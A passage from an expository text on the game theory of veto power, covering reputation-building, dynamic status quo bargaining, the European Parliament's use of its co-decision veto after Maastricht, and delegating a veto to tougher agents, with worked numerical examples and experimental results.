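When there is no last question, the outcome can depend on expectations even if everyone knows the veto holder's type. She has a reason to hold out if proposers expect her to, and expect that if she gives way once she will keep giving way, but if they expect her to give way whatever happens, she may as well do so. This is consistent with Primo's result, which concerned repeated offers on one question that an acceptance would settle for good. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, explains that a very wide range of outcomes is possible in games of this kind, but that a little doubt about the long-lived player's type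 overturns this conclusion.

Opponents' doubt about whether the veto holder is committed to a strategy rules out the outcomes that are bad for her. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) studied a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived opponents. They assumed there is some chance, however small, that she is a type who always plays the strategy she would choose to commit to if she could. They proved that her payoff in every Nash equilibrium then has a lower bound, which approaches her payoff from full commitment as she becomes more patient.

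Suppose the game with offers of 0.5 and 0.7 now has no last question, and the veto holder always rejects 0.7. A proposer will offer 0.7 only if he thinks the chance of rejection is below two-sevenths. Since a committed type is certain to reject it, each rejection multiplies the probability that she is committed by at least three and a half. If that probability starts at 1 percent, it is at least 3.5 percent after one rejection, 12 percent after two and 43 percent after three. No proposer would then offer 0.7, so at most three proposers can test her, and after that she gets 0.5 every time.

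In the worst case, the three tests come first and the veto holder gains nothing from them. If she values each question at 99 percent of the one before, holding out is still worth 97 percent of what full commitment would be. If she values it at 80 percent, the figure falls to 51 percent. Even if the initial chance that she is committed is only one in a million, at most eleven proposers would test her.

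A reputation can therefore make her threat to reject proposals credible, much as the public pledges discussed earlier do, but without an audience to punish her for breaking her word. If anyone tests her, she must bear the losses from the early rejections.

Levine and Fudenberg note that their result has to be modified when players do not move at the same time, because opponents may be unable to tell two strategies apart. Suppose a veto holder wants to be known for accepting everything from 0 to 0.4 and rejecting everything above it. If all her proposers offer 0.8, they see only rejections, which is also what they would see if she rejected every change. A proposer who thinks she may be that inflexible has little reason to come down to 0.4, and may do better to keep offering 0.8 in case she gives way. To get the offer she wants, the veto holder has to convince proposers that she would accept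 0.4 as well as that she would reject anything higher. Saying publicly what she would accept may help.

### What weakens a reputation

The short-lived proposers in these models never test the veto holder just to learn what she is like, because somebody else would benefit from the information. A proposer who makes all twenty offers might test her, because an early offer of 0.7 risks 0.5 once, and if she gives way, he can gain an extra 0.2 on every later question. Legislative leaders, who may be in office as long as the president, are closer to this case than to a series of short-lived proposers.

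Schmidt showed in 1993 that a veto holder can still count on the benefits of commitment against a lasting opponent under two conditions. She must be much more patient than he is, and the strategy she would like to commit to must leave him with no more than he could secure on his own. The second condition fails in the running example, because the proposer does much better with an outcome of 0.4 than with the status quo. It nearly holds for the president who wants a larger budget than Congress does, because he demands almost everything Congress would be willing to give.

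If the proposer is as patient as the veto holder, he can try to build a reputation of his own. Abreu and Gul (2000) studied a single bargain in which either side might be a type that never lowers its demand. Ordinary bargainers on both sides then imitate the stubborn types, and each waits for the other to give in. A side does worse if it is less patient, or if its opponent thinks it less likely to be stubborn. Both bargainers in this model can make demands, so the results do not apply directly to a veto holder, but they suggest that a long relationship with one proposer may bring her harmful delay instead of good offers.

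A reputation also has to carry over from one question to the next. McCarty's predictions hold if the president's preferences on different issues are highly correlated, even if not identical. In the example with two questions, Congress makes the mild second offer only if it thinks the chance of an extremist is above 37.5 percent. Suppose a veto on taxes proves that the president is extreme on taxes, but leaves only a 30 percent chance that he is extreme on farming. Congress then offers 0.8 on the farm bill, so the tax veto gains him nothing on farming.

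Even a well-earned reputation may not last. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson found in 2004 that if opponents see a player's behaviour only imperfectly, they eventually work out whether she is really committed. An uncommitted player is tempted to give way when others may not notice, and these small differences from committed behaviour add up over a long record. Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee still holds at the start of the relationship, since the reputation may last a long time before it wears away. A veto holder is likely to face this problem when people can argue about whether a compromise met her terms. If she accepts many such compromises, proposers may gradually conclude that her limit is higher than she claims.

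### When later proposers can see past answers

A reputation cannot form if later proposers don't know how the veto holder has behaved. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, used this to test whether people reject offers for the sake of their reputation. They ran series of ten ultimatum games, each over 10 units of money and with a new pairing. Proposers learned how their current responder had answered past offers in one condition but not in the other. In every game, responders stated the smallest amount they would accept, so the experiment measured their limits directly.

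When past answers were hidden, responders set limits of about 3 units on average. When the same people moved to the condition with visible answers, their limits immediately rose to more than 4, and proposers had to raise their offers. In groups that played the conditions in the opposite order, the limits dropped as soon as the answers became hidden. Of the 94 responders, 82 percent set a higher limit when proposers could see their record, and the rest kept theirs roughly the same.

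The immediate change is good evidence that people understand the value of a tough reputation without having to learn it from experience. But the change was moderate. The average limit, a little above 4, was still less than half the money, so most responders were not trying to get everything a fully committed responder could demand.

Responders who asked for 3 units when nobody could see their record had no reputation to gain. It seems more likely that many responders really object to low offers than that they carry a habit of dealing with the same partners repeatedly into the laboratory. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, argue against the habit explanation because subjects clearly distinguish lasting partners from strangers. In one experiment where people contributed to a common fund and could punish each other, they gave 95 percent of their money in lasting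 groups but only 60 to 70 percent in one-off encounters.

*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that exaggerating one's toughness may only be worthwhile if some responders are committed to rejecting low offers. The limits in the hidden condition are consistent with some responders being committed in this way. Responders who would have accepted less can then imitate them when their own record is visible.

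Rejections can change a proposer's behaviour even without a visible record, but the benefit goes to the next responder, not to the one who gave up her share by rejecting. In another experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, proposers who had just had an offer rejected raised their next offer, to a different responder, by 7 percent of the money.

### When each decision becomes the next status quo

A veto can also gain strength over many decisions without anyone learning anything about its holder. In *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, Nunnari (2021) studied a committee of three that repeatedly divides a fixed sum. One member has a veto, and a proposal needs her vote and one other. If it fails, the previous division applies again, so each accepted proposal becomes the new status quo. Each member only wants as much money as possible, and all three know this.

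Unlike the veto holders discussed so far, Nunnari's veto holder can also make proposals. In his basic model, each member has a one-in-three chance of proposing in each round. He found an equilibrium in which the veto holder eventually gets almost everything, whatever the original division.

Suppose the veto holder and a second member each have 30 of 60 tokens, and a third member has none. Members value each round at 75 percent of the one before. When the veto holder proposes, she needs only one other vote, and the third member will accept less than the second. In this equilibrium, he asks for 15 tokens, half of what the second member has, so the veto holder can take 45 and leave the second member with nothing. The next time she proposes, she gets the second member's vote for 7.5 and takes 52.5. When one of the others proposes, he has to leave her what she already has, so her share never falls.

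The member with nothing would gain immediately from any positive amount, but he asks for 15 because a larger share for the veto holder will leave less for him to take when he gets to propose. If members valued each round half as much as the one before, he would settle for 7.5, and the veto holder's share would rise faster. If they ignored the future, he would accept a share of zero, and she could take all 60 at once.

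A veto holder can gain from a moving status quo only if she sometimes gets to propose. Even if her chance of proposing is small, she gets almost everything in the end, but more slowly. If she can never propose, she keeps exactly her original share for ever, because the other members offer her no more than she needs to accept. Nunnari proves that this holds in all equilibria that meet certain conditions of continuity and consistency.

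Nunnari tested the version in which every member is equally likely to propose, using 96 students in San Diego who formed 480 committees during the experiment. Each round, a committee divided 60 tokens worth 2 dollars in total, and a die roll then decided whether it would continue. The chance of continuing was three in four in some sessions, to represent more patient members, and one in two in others, to represent less patient ones.

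The veto holder's average share rose over time, and more slowly in the patient committees, as the theory predicts. Once she had at least two-thirds of the money, she still had at least two-thirds after the next round 97 to 98 percent of the time. But divisions that gave each member at least a quarter lasted longer than the theory predicts. Another such division followed in the next round 80 percent of the time in patient committees and 55 percent in impatient ones. The theory fails more clearly for the impatient committees, because the only stable outcome it allows for them is the veto holder taking everything.

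Proposals by students without a veto also raised the veto holder's share when they passed, by an average of 3.9 tokens in patient committees and 6.8 in impatient ones, although in theory they should not have raised it at all. Some of this may reflect which proposals passed, since all the proposals these students made, including those that failed, would have left her slightly worse off on average. A veto holder who could not make proposals might also gain something in practice, but every veto holder in the experiment could make them.

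## How the European Parliament strengthened its veto in the 1990s

A public commitment and a reputation for rejection can support each other. The European Parliament relied on both after November 1993, when the Maastricht Treaty gave it a veto over some European Union laws. For more than 40 years before that, the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, had the final say. Fontaine, Imbeni and Verde i Aldea (1999) recall in *Activity Report* that many on the Council's side doubted whether the Parliament could handle its new role. This is an insider account, as all three were vice-presidents of the Parliament who led its negotiating teams.

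### The Council's last move

The new procedure was called co-decision. The Commission, the Union's executive, drafted a proposal. The Parliament gave its opinion, and the Council adopted its own version. The Parliament could then propose amendments. If the Council did not accept them all, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side had six weeks to agree on a joint text. Both institutions then had to approve that text.

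If the committee failed to agree, the Council could confirm its own version within six weeks, with or without the Parliament's amendments. That text became law unless more than half of all the Parliament's members voted to reject it within another six weeks.

This let the Council make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the running example, with the Parliament as the veto holder, members who judged each text on its merits would not veto 0.8. The Council had no reason to settle for less in the talks, because it could let them fail and then confirm 0.8. Rasmussen (2000), in *Institutional Games Rational Actors Play*, attributes a similar argument to the political scientists George Tsebelis and Geoffrey Garrett, who expected the Parliament to accept a text only slightly better than the status quo.

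The Council would be in a weaker position if it expected the Parliament to reject any text the two sides had not agreed on. Failed talks would then leave both with the status quo, so the Council would have to bargain. If they divided the gain equally, the outcome would be 0.4. Rasmussen expects talks without the Council's last move to end at about 0.7, halfway between the two ideal points of 0.4 and 1.

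### A rule that forced a vote

Before the treaty took effect, the Parliament prepared for the Council's last move. Under Rule 78 of the European Parliament's rules of procedure (October 1993 edition), if talks failed, the Parliament's president would ask the Commission to withdraw its proposal and ask the Council not to confirm its own text "under any circumstances". If the Council did so anyway, the Council's president would be invited to justify the decision before the full Parliament. The text would go on the agenda automatically, nobody could amend it, and members would vote once, on a motion to reject it.

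Under the treaty, the Council's text became law if the Parliament did nothing. Rule 78 guaranteed a vote on a motion to reject that text, so members could not give way simply by leaving the matter off the agenda. But they could still vote against the motion, which made the rule much weaker than the binding commitments discussed earlier. The rule also left the treaty's voting threshold in place, so every member who abstained or stayed away helped the Council.

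### The voice telephony directive

An early dispute concerned a directive on voice telephony, which was to give telephone users certain rights across the Union. The Parliament wanted stronger guarantees for users, but the harder dispute was about "comitology", the system of committees through which national officials supervise the Commission when it fills in the details of a law. The Parliament thought that, as joint author of the law, it should have a say in this supervision too. The talks ended without agreement on 26 April 1994. A British minister told the House of Commons that on 30 May the Council had confirmed in principle the text it adopted the previous June, with none of the Parliament's amendments (Hansard 1994).

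The Council could have made it harder for the Parliament to respond. The Parliament held no full session in June because of the European elections, and a six-week deadline starting on 30 May would have ended on 11 July. Fontaine and colleagues report that the Council agreed to delay its formal decision until the end of June so that the new Parliament could vote. On 19 July members rejected the text by 379 votes to 45, with 13 abstentions, passing the 284 votes needed for rejection.

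A rejection is the strongest evidence of a veto holder's toughness when she gives up something she wanted. Members probably wanted a directive, since the European Parliament followed the rejection with its *Resolution on the need for further action by the Community* (1994) in September. But some may have preferred no directive to this one. Rasmussen thinks the committee system mattered most, because accepting the Council's version would have set a precedent for later laws.

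The loss was also temporary. The Council adopted a position on a new version (CORDIS, *Council common position on the application of open network provision*), which became Directive 95/62/EC. By July 1996 ministers were already asking for amendments to it (Hansard, 1996). The Council still insisted on a committee of national experts for this directive, and the Parliament decided not to fight over the committee again.

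By then the Parliament had gained something on comitology in general, through a provisional agreement that the institutions signed on 20 December 1994. That autumn its negotiators had held up other laws, including one on the engine power of motorcycles, while they waited for a settlement. The July vote may have helped to bring about the settlement, but it was not the only pressure, because the Parliament was also using delay.

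### What the Council did next

After the voice telephony vote, the Council never again put a text of its own to a rejection vote, but this is limited evidence because it had only one chance to do so. Fontaine and colleagues list 66 conciliations under the Maastricht rules, 61 of them after that vote. In 59 of the 61, the two sides reached an agreement that became law. In another, on patents for biotechnological inventions, the committee agreed on a text in 1995 but the full Parliament voted it down by 240 to 188. In the remaining case, a 1998 proposal for a committee on securities, the talks failed and the Council could have confirmed its own text, but it let the proposal lapse.

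The available figures do not show that the Council conceded more in the talks that succeeded, as we would also expect if the Parliament's threat had become more convincing. In conciliation in 1994, the Council accepted 44 percent of the Parliament's amendments unchanged and another 26 percent as compromises. In 1999 the figures were 8 and 59 percent, so the total fell slightly, from 70 to 67 percent. But the comparison is rough, because the 1994 figures include talks from before and after the July vote, and the Parliament may have asked for more once it was surer of its position.

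The biotechnology vote also shows how much the Parliament needed a broad majority to block a text that the Council confirmed on its own. A joint text failed unless most of those voting approved it, so 240 votes against were enough to reject this one. If the Council had confirmed the same text on its own, it would have become law, because the Parliament would have needed 314 votes to stop it.

That vote raised doubts about whether the Parliament's negotiators could speak for its members. The vice-presidents responded by working more closely with the political groups. In 1998, when the negotiators voted to reject the securities proposal, the Council did not ask for a vote of the full Parliament. Fontaine and colleagues take this as a sign that the negotiators had become credible.

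### Why the threat was credible

The Parliament could expect to negotiate with the Council again on many laws. Suppose the Council confirms a text at 0.7, which is 0.1 better for the Parliament than the status quo. If the Parliament rejects the text, it gives up that 0.1. If the rejection improves the outcome of each of the next 61 conciliations by even 0.002, and all the laws matter equally, the Parliament gains more than it gave up. Rasmussen therefore calls the 1994 vote a "reputational investment". The members who cast it had also just been elected, so they had a full five-year term in which to benefit.

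The Council was also going to be there for years, so it could have tried to wear the Parliament down by confirming one text after another. Farrell and Héritier (2002), in *Formal and Informal Institutions under Codecision*, give several reasons why the Parliament was better placed to hold out:

- A different government takes the Council's chair every six months, and its prestige depends heavily on the laws it can get through in that time. The Parliament can afford to wait longer.
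- Voters put less pressure on members of the Parliament than on national governments, so a failed law is less of a political problem for the members.
- The national officials who prepare the Council's decisions have to cover many subjects with a limited staff, while each parliamentary committee can concentrate on one area. Long negotiations are therefore harder on the Council's side.

The point about the chair is less convincing for the Council as a whole, since the other governments stay in the Council when the chair changes. A group of governments that cared enough about comitology could have kept fighting over it under several successive chairs.

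The public vote probably affected voters less than a president's public pledge does, because few people choose a member of the European Parliament for their position on telephone directives. But the Council would see the result, and if the Parliament had let the first confirmed text through, the Council would have had good reason to do the same again.

It also helped that the dispute was about the Parliament's own powers. Comitology came up in one law after another, so a rejection in a telephone case helped indicate what the Parliament would do in a securities case. Comitology was the Parliament's main reason both times the committee failed to agree, in 1994 and 1998. Members gave up, or at least delayed, a single law to gain influence over later ones.

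### Why the governments gave up the right

The governments agreed on the Treaty of Amsterdam in June 1997, and it took effect on 1 May 1999. The treaty removed the Council's last move. If the conciliation committee fails to agree, the proposal now lapses, and the Parliament no longer needs an absolute majority to stop it at that stage.

Hix (2002), in *Constitutional Agenda-Setting Through Discretion in Rule Interpretation*, argues that the Parliament brought this about. The Maastricht rules were incomplete, and the governments did not know exactly how they would work. The Parliament could therefore interpret them to its own advantage and threaten not to cooperate unless the governments accepted its interpretation. According to Rasmussen, the governments might then have agreed to change the treaty because the Council's right to confirm a text on its own was worthless if the Parliament would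 reject any such text, so they lost nothing by giving it up. Restoring the procedure they had originally intended would have required all the governments to agree.

Moravcsik and Nicolaïdis (1999), in *Explaining the Treaty of Amsterdam*, think the governments had their own reasons to strengthen the Parliament. Many wanted the Union to look more democratic, and Germany, Italy and the Netherlands led a group that had long favoured a stronger Parliament. Social Democrats also favoured it because their side was strong in the Parliament and they expected it to support social and environmental regulation. France and Britain had traditionally opposed the change, but both softened their positions after the left won elections there in spring 1997. President Chirac, who remained in office, accepted the new French position and called the question secondary.

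Moravcsik and Nicolaïdis also found that few of the Parliament's successful proposals at the Amsterdam talks were unique to it. This counts against the idea that the Parliament won by having better ideas or information in the talks. It is weaker evidence against Hix's argument that the Parliament had its influence earlier, by changing how the old procedure worked before the talks to revise it.

Hix's argument explains the rest of the treaty less well. The governments also extended co-decision to many new subjects, including 15 that the Commission had not asked for. The Parliament gained a veto on those subjects, so the governments gave up power that its conduct under the old rules could not already have taken from them. They must have had some other reason to agree. In a later study that the Parliament commissioned, Héritier, Moury and colleagues give weight to both concern about democratic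 legitimacy and bargaining over ambiguous treaty rules. That seems the most reasonable reading, although it leaves open how much each contributed to ending the Council's right.

If the right was already worthless, the conservative governments of Britain and France should have been willing to abolish it before the 1997 elections, even while they opposed extending co-decision. If they fought to keep it, and only their successors gave it up, the change of government mattered more. It may be possible to check this, because Moravcsik and Nicolaïdis mention a parliamentary report that listed the positions of 15 governments on 237 issues a year before the talks ended.

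The Council's decision not to confirm its text in 1998 cannot settle the question, because the governments had already agreed to abolish its right to confirm a text. Before Amsterdam, the committee had failed to agree only once, in 1994, and the Council then confirmed its text. The Council's internal papers from 1995 to 1997 would be better evidence if they show whether officials still expected to gain anything by confirming a text, or had begun to make concessions because they no longer did.

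Another possibility is that the right never mattered much. *Institutional Reform and Codecision in the European Union*, which compares formal models of the two procedures, concludes that the Amsterdam version did not increase the Parliament's powers. In that case, the governments could have given up the right without losing much, even if the Parliament had never rejected anything.

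## Handing the veto to a tougher agent

The European Parliament had a reason to reject one law, since it expected to negotiate many more. A veto holder who faces a single proposal has no such reason to hold out, but she can give her veto to someone who does. Schelling uses car insurance as an example. After an accident, a driver may threaten to go to court unless the other side offers better terms. The other side can doubt the threat, because a trial is costly and the driver will probably never need a reputation for going to court. An insurance company will need one for its later claims, so its threat is more convincing.

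The insurer is useful because its interests differ from the driver's. Schelling also describes agents who are useful because nobody can change their instructions in time. A board of directors may authorise an agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house, and then be unable to meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, he has nothing to gain by pressing the agent for a higher price. A government negotiating abroad is in a similar position if a law limits what it can concede and the legislature will not reconvene in time to amend the law.

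Economists use the term "principal" for the person on whose behalf an agent acts. Giving an agent fixed instructions is a form of commitment, so the earlier results apply. In the running example, if the principal tells the agent to reject anything above 0.4, and the proposer knows that the agent will obey, the proposer offers 0.4. If the agent instead follows his own preferences, the principal has to choose the right person.

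### Choosing the delegate's ideal point

Suppose the status quo is 0, the proposer's ideal point is 1 and the principal's is 0.4. The principal gives her veto to a delegate with an ideal point of d, who judges every proposal by its distance from d. He accepts anything up to 2d, so the proposer offers 2d. The principal wants an offer of 0.4, so her best delegate has an ideal point of 0.2. She then gains 0.4, as much as she would from full commitment.

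With the status quo at q and the principal's ideal point at p, a delegate with ideal point d accepts anything up to 2d − q. Setting this limit equal to p gives d = (p + q)/2, so the best delegate's ideal point is halfway between the status quo and the principal's ideal point.

The principal does not need to know exactly what the proposer wants. If the proposer's ideal point turned out to be 0.3, he would propose 0.3 and the delegate would accept, as the principal would have done. She also has some room for error in choosing the delegate. A delegate at 0.1 would bring an offer of 0.2 and one at 0.3 an offer of 0.6, and she would gain 0.2 either way. It would be a serious mistake to choose someone keener on change than she is. A delegate at 0.45 would accept 0.9, which is worse for her than the status quo.

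She does need to know the status quo. The table shows what happens if she appoints a delegate at 0.2 and the status quo turns out to be something else.

| Status quo | Best delegate | Outcome with a bare veto | Outcome with a delegate at 0.2 | Her gain over the status quo with this delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
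| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.3 (no deal) | 0 |

In the last row, the delegate thinks the status quo is already too high, so he blocks every increase. This leaves the principal no worse off than a bare veto would, because the proposer would have offered her 0.5, which is as far from her ideal point as 0.3 is. But if the proposer's ideal point were 0.45, he would offer 0.45, and the delegate would block a change that would have gained her 0.05. She can lose much more than that. With the status quo at −0.5 and the proposer at 1, she would gain 0.3 without a delegate and nothing with one whose ideal point is −0.6.

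A delegate who handles several questions is therefore a compromise. Suppose the status quo is 0 on one question and 0.2 on another. The principal could gain 0.4 on the first and 0.2 on the second by appointing a separate delegate for each, but no more than 0.4 in total by appointing one delegate for both. An agent instructed to reject everything above 0.4 would get her the full 0.6, if he obeyed.

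Instructions can also get results that a delegate's own preferences would not. The president who wanted a larger budget than Congress did had an ideal point of 1, Congress had one of 0.3, and the status quo was 0. He needed to reject 0.3 to get 0.59. Any delegate who prefers no change to an increase of 0.3 will like an increase of 0.59 even less. This president needs an agent who will turn down a small improvement on principle or to protect his own reputation.

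### Delegates who also make proposals

Members of a legislature usually make proposals as well as vote on them, and a delegate who wants little change will also propose little. Klumpp (2010), in *Strategic Voting and Conservatism in Legislative Elections*, studied this trade-off in a model where each district elects a representative, one representative chosen at random makes the single proposal, and a majority must approve it.

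In one of his examples, the status quo is 0 and the median voters of five districts have ideal points of −2, −1, 4.2, 9 and 10. If the middle district elected someone at 4.2, the representatives at 9 and 10 could pass 8.4. It elects someone at 2.1 instead, so those two can pass at most 4.2, which is what its median voter wants. The drawback is that its own representative, who has a one-in-five chance of proposing, will propose 2.1 rather than 4.2. On average, the outcome is 2.1 away from the median voter's ideal point, compared with 3.36 if the representative shared her views.

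The trade is often a good one because moving the delegate 0.1 towards the status quo lowers the most he will accept by 0.2. In the running example, the halfway delegate remains the principal's best choice even if he sometimes makes the proposal himself, as long as he makes fewer than two-thirds of the proposals. If he makes more than that, she does better with a delegate who shares her views.

If many districts do this at once, they can all lose. In another of Klumpp's examples, the median voters are at 3.5, 4, 4.5, 9 and 10, and the first three districts may each elect someone at 2.25. A majority in every district would prefer a certain 4.5 to the resulting mixture of 2.25 and 4.5. But no single district wants to switch, because a representative more open to change would allow the districts at 9 and 10 to pass something much further away.

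The benefit of a tough delegate also depends on whether the others need the delegate's vote. Harstad (2008), in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*, modelled districts that vote on a shared project and can pay one another for support. A delegate who values the project less pays less towards it if he belongs to the majority. But the majority is made up of the delegates who are easiest to please, and it makes everyone else pay. Districts therefore choose reluctant delegates when a decision requires nearly everyone's consent, and enthusiastic ones when a small majority is enough. A true veto holder is at the end of this scale that favours reluctant delegates, because no decision can pass without her consent.

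Harstad thinks the European Union fits this pattern. Observers often describe the Council, which typically needs unanimity or a large majority, as more attached to the status quo than the Commission or the Parliament. This evidence is only suggestive, since voters choose national governments for many reasons besides how they will bargain in Brussels.

Legislators can reject proposals for reasons other than attachment to the status quo. In *Representation in Collective Policymaking*, Gibbs and Judd (2025) studied a legislature that keeps bargaining until a majority accepts a proposal. Any agreement is better than none, but the median member can still reject an extreme proposal because a more moderate one may follow. A principal who appoints a moderate representative makes a more moderate proposal more likely, so extreme members have to moderate theirs even if the representative's vote is not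 decisive. They find that the principal never strictly prefers a representative more extreme than herself.

### What the proposer has to know

A tough delegate improves the offer only if the proposer has reason to think he is tough. If the proposer in the running example thinks the delegate shares the principal's views, he proposes 0.8, the delegate vetoes it, and the status quo remains. A proposer who is unsure lowers his proposal to 0.4 only if he thinks the delegate is likely enough to be tough, as with any veto holder whose type he does not know.

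*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves that when players can hire agents under contracts that are common knowledge, any Pareto optimal outcome (one where no player can gain without another losing) can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. The result does not favour either side, because both can hire agents. A proposer who moves first could also appoint an agent with orders never to offer less than 0.8.

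Outsiders can often see who the agent is but not how the principal pays or instructs him. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a hidden contract can still act as a commitment. He found that it adds no new Nash equilibrium outcomes if two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard, and the agent must have the same preferences over income and effort as the principal.

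This is less discouraging for a veto holder than it sounds, because an offer of 0.4 was already a Nash equilibrium outcome in the running example. That outcome depended on her rejecting higher offers, which she would not have done, but an agent would reject them if his pay depended on it.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, use a small ultimatum game to show how a responder could gain by delegating her veto. The proposer can make a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives him $1 and her $5. On her own, she would accept the low offer, so he makes it. She can instead hire an agent to respond for her. "Tough" terms pay the agent only if he rejects a low offer or accepts a high one, while "weak" terms pay him only if he accepts. If the proposer sees that the terms are tough, he makes the high offer, and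 the responder gains as long as hiring the agent costs her less than $4 in total.

If the proposer sees the agent but not the agent's terms, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires a tough agent and gets the high offer. In the other, she hires nobody, because a proposer who met an agent would think there was at least a one-in-five chance that the agent's terms were weak, and would risk the low offer. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the second kind is unreasonable. A responder who wanted to accept the low offer could do so herself without paying an agent, so the proposer should infer that any agent she hires is tough.

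That inference is weaker when people have other reasons to hire agents. A busy or inexperienced responder may hire an agent just to negotiate for him, so the other side can infer little about the agent's terms from his presence. But Katz points out that terms written for ordinary reasons can also commit an agent by accident. Suppose firms commonly motivate salespeople by paying them nothing on sales below a certain price. Such a salesperson has no reason to accept a lower price, and a buyer who knows the custom will expect this without seeing the contract.

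### Overruling the delegate

Once an offer has arrived, the principal may regret appointing a tough delegate. If the proposer offers 0.7, she prefers it to the status quo, but the delegate at 0.2 does not. If she can dismiss him and accept the offer herself, she will, and a proposer who expects this goes back to offering 0.8.

If the principal can dismiss her delegate but suffers a loss by doing so, that loss works like the penalty for breaking a pledge. Suppose it is 0.1. If she appoints a delegate at 0.2, the proposer can offer 0.7, and she would be just willing to dismiss the delegate to get it. The loss from dismissing him would cancel her gain from the offer. She would do better to appoint a delegate at 0.35, who would accept 0.7 himself. She would then gain 0.1 and have no reason to dismiss him over any higher offer. A principal who can easily replace her delegate should therefore choose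 one only slightly tougher than herself.

The principal and the agent can also agree to change the contract. If a term makes the agent reject an acceptable offer, and both know what the proposer has offered, they can always do better by cancelling the term and sharing the gain. The contract then has no effect on the proposer. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, found that a contract can still influence the proposer if one party to it cannot see the offer.

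In their example, a responder signs a contract with a third party and then plays an ultimatum game herself. A low offer is worth 1 to her and a high one is worth 3. She promises the third party a fee, which is lower by 1 if she rejects the offer. After a low offer, rejecting saves her 1 in fees and accepting gains her 1, so she is willing to reject. If she asks the third party for a lower fee because the offer was low, the third party cannot tell whether it really was low, since she would like to pay less after a high offer too. The third party therefore refuses. The proposer foresees all this and makes the high offer.

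This protection works only if the third party can never verify the offer. That may be true in a private sale, where the owner sees only whether the agent has sold the item, but it is hard to imagine for a bill or a treaty, whose text is usually public by the time anyone has to approve it. Gerratana and Koçkesen also describe a different simple game in which hiding the first move does not help. In politics, rules that make an appointment hard to undo, such as fixed terms of office, are probably a better safeguard than secrecy.

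In *Delegated Bargaining*, Kosterina (2021) models a principal bargaining with an opponent who makes all the offers. In each round, the principal either responds herself or lets her agent respond, so she can take back the negotiation at any time. The agent, unlike the principal, knows how costly an agreement would be. His interests overlap with hers, but he benefits only from a deal he makes himself.

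If the principal could delegate permanently, the opponent would face the problem Coase described and would make a generous offer at once. But the principal cannot promise to stay out. After enough rejections, she concludes that the agent's costs must be high, takes over, and immediately accepts the opponent's offer. Because the opponent can wait for this, he is less generous from the start.

Kosterina shows that an agent can still get the principal a better deal than she would get alone, but only at the beginning of the talks. If the talks drag on, she no longer gains from having him there. The most she can get is also strictly less than if she could delegate permanently. The opponent does better when the agent's interests are closer to the principal's, so an agent who agrees with her about everything is not her ideal negotiator.

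### Buying the delegate

A proposer who cannot persuade the principal to dismiss her delegate may try to bribe him. In the running example, the delegate at 0.2 accepts 0.4 without payment. If he cares about the outcome as much as the proposer does, a bribe is pointless, because each further move towards 1 hurts him as much as it helps the proposer. If he cares half as much, the proposer can offer 1 with a side payment worth 0.3 and still gain 0.3 compared with proposing 0.4.

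The principal would then be 0.6 from her ideal point, compared with 0.4 under the status quo. She would have vetoed this outcome herself. A delegate who can be bribed may therefore harm her more than one who is too tough, because the tough delegate might reject a good offer but can't leave her worse off than under the status quo. An agent with strict instructions and no stake in the outcome is especially cheap to bribe unless he would be punished for disobeying. The insurer is a safer choice because anyone who wants it to give way has to compensate it for the damage to its later claims.

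Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, assume there is no bribery and show how much a seller can then gain from a tough agent. The seller does not know what her item is worth to the buyer, and she publicly hires an agent to sell it. She sets a minimum price and pays the agent a commission only on what he gets above it, so he will not sell for less. This strengthens his bargaining position with buyers who value the item highly, but he loses every buyer who values it below the minimum.

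In one of the numerical examples, the delegate fails to reach a deal 39 percent of the time, and these failures destroy about 16 percent of the total possible gain. The seller's average payoff is still more than 65 percent higher than it would be if she ignored how the contract affects the bargaining, but the buyers lose more than she gains.

Cai and Cont see an example in American car dealerships, which commonly calculate a salesperson's commission from the car's invoice price. Manufacturers later refund the dealer part of that price, typically 2 to 3 percent, and offer other rebates. The dealer could therefore profit from some sales below the invoice price, but a salesperson who earns nothing on them will refuse. The dealer also has reason not to make exceptions, because the same staff will negotiate with other customers the next day.

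### Experiments with agents

Laboratory results give less support to the idea that an agent helps the responder. They also suggest that an agent can help the proposer, for reasons mostly unrelated to commitment.

People who bargain face to face in the laboratory rarely waste a possible gain, yet real negotiations often break down. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, suggested that real negotiations break down more often because agents usually conduct them. In their experiment, inefficiency rose substantially when agents bargained in place of principals. The theory would predict this if principals gave their agents tough terms, but the rise does not show whether the principals who did so came out ahead.

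In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) studied delegation by each side of an ultimatum game separately. When a responder used a delegate and the proposer could not observe their arrangement, the responder's share fell. Proposers expected the delegate to accept a low offer more readily than the responder would. Koçkesen and Ok had argued that a proposer should infer the opposite. The proposers' expectation makes sense if much of a responder's strength in this game comes from resentment, since a proposer may well think that a hired agent will feel less of it.

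The proposer's share rose when he used a delegate, whether he had to or chose to. He didn't need a commitment device, because he already made the take-it-or-leave-it offer, and he could openly pay the delegate to be unfair. Later experiments suggest that blame explains the increase. Bartling and Fischbacher found in 2012 that people punish an unkind decision less when the person behind it has delegated it, even though they understand why he did so. If responders are less willing to reject an unfair offer that comes through an intermediary, a proposer who uses one can offer them less.

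People can also exploit this by pretending to delegate. *Lying about Delegation* describes an ultimatum game in which the proposer could let a third party divide the money, and the responder could not check whether he had. Some proposers chose the division themselves and said that the third party had chosen it. A veto holder can likewise claim that a stubborn partner has the final word, but the proposer has reason to doubt her unless the arrangement is public.

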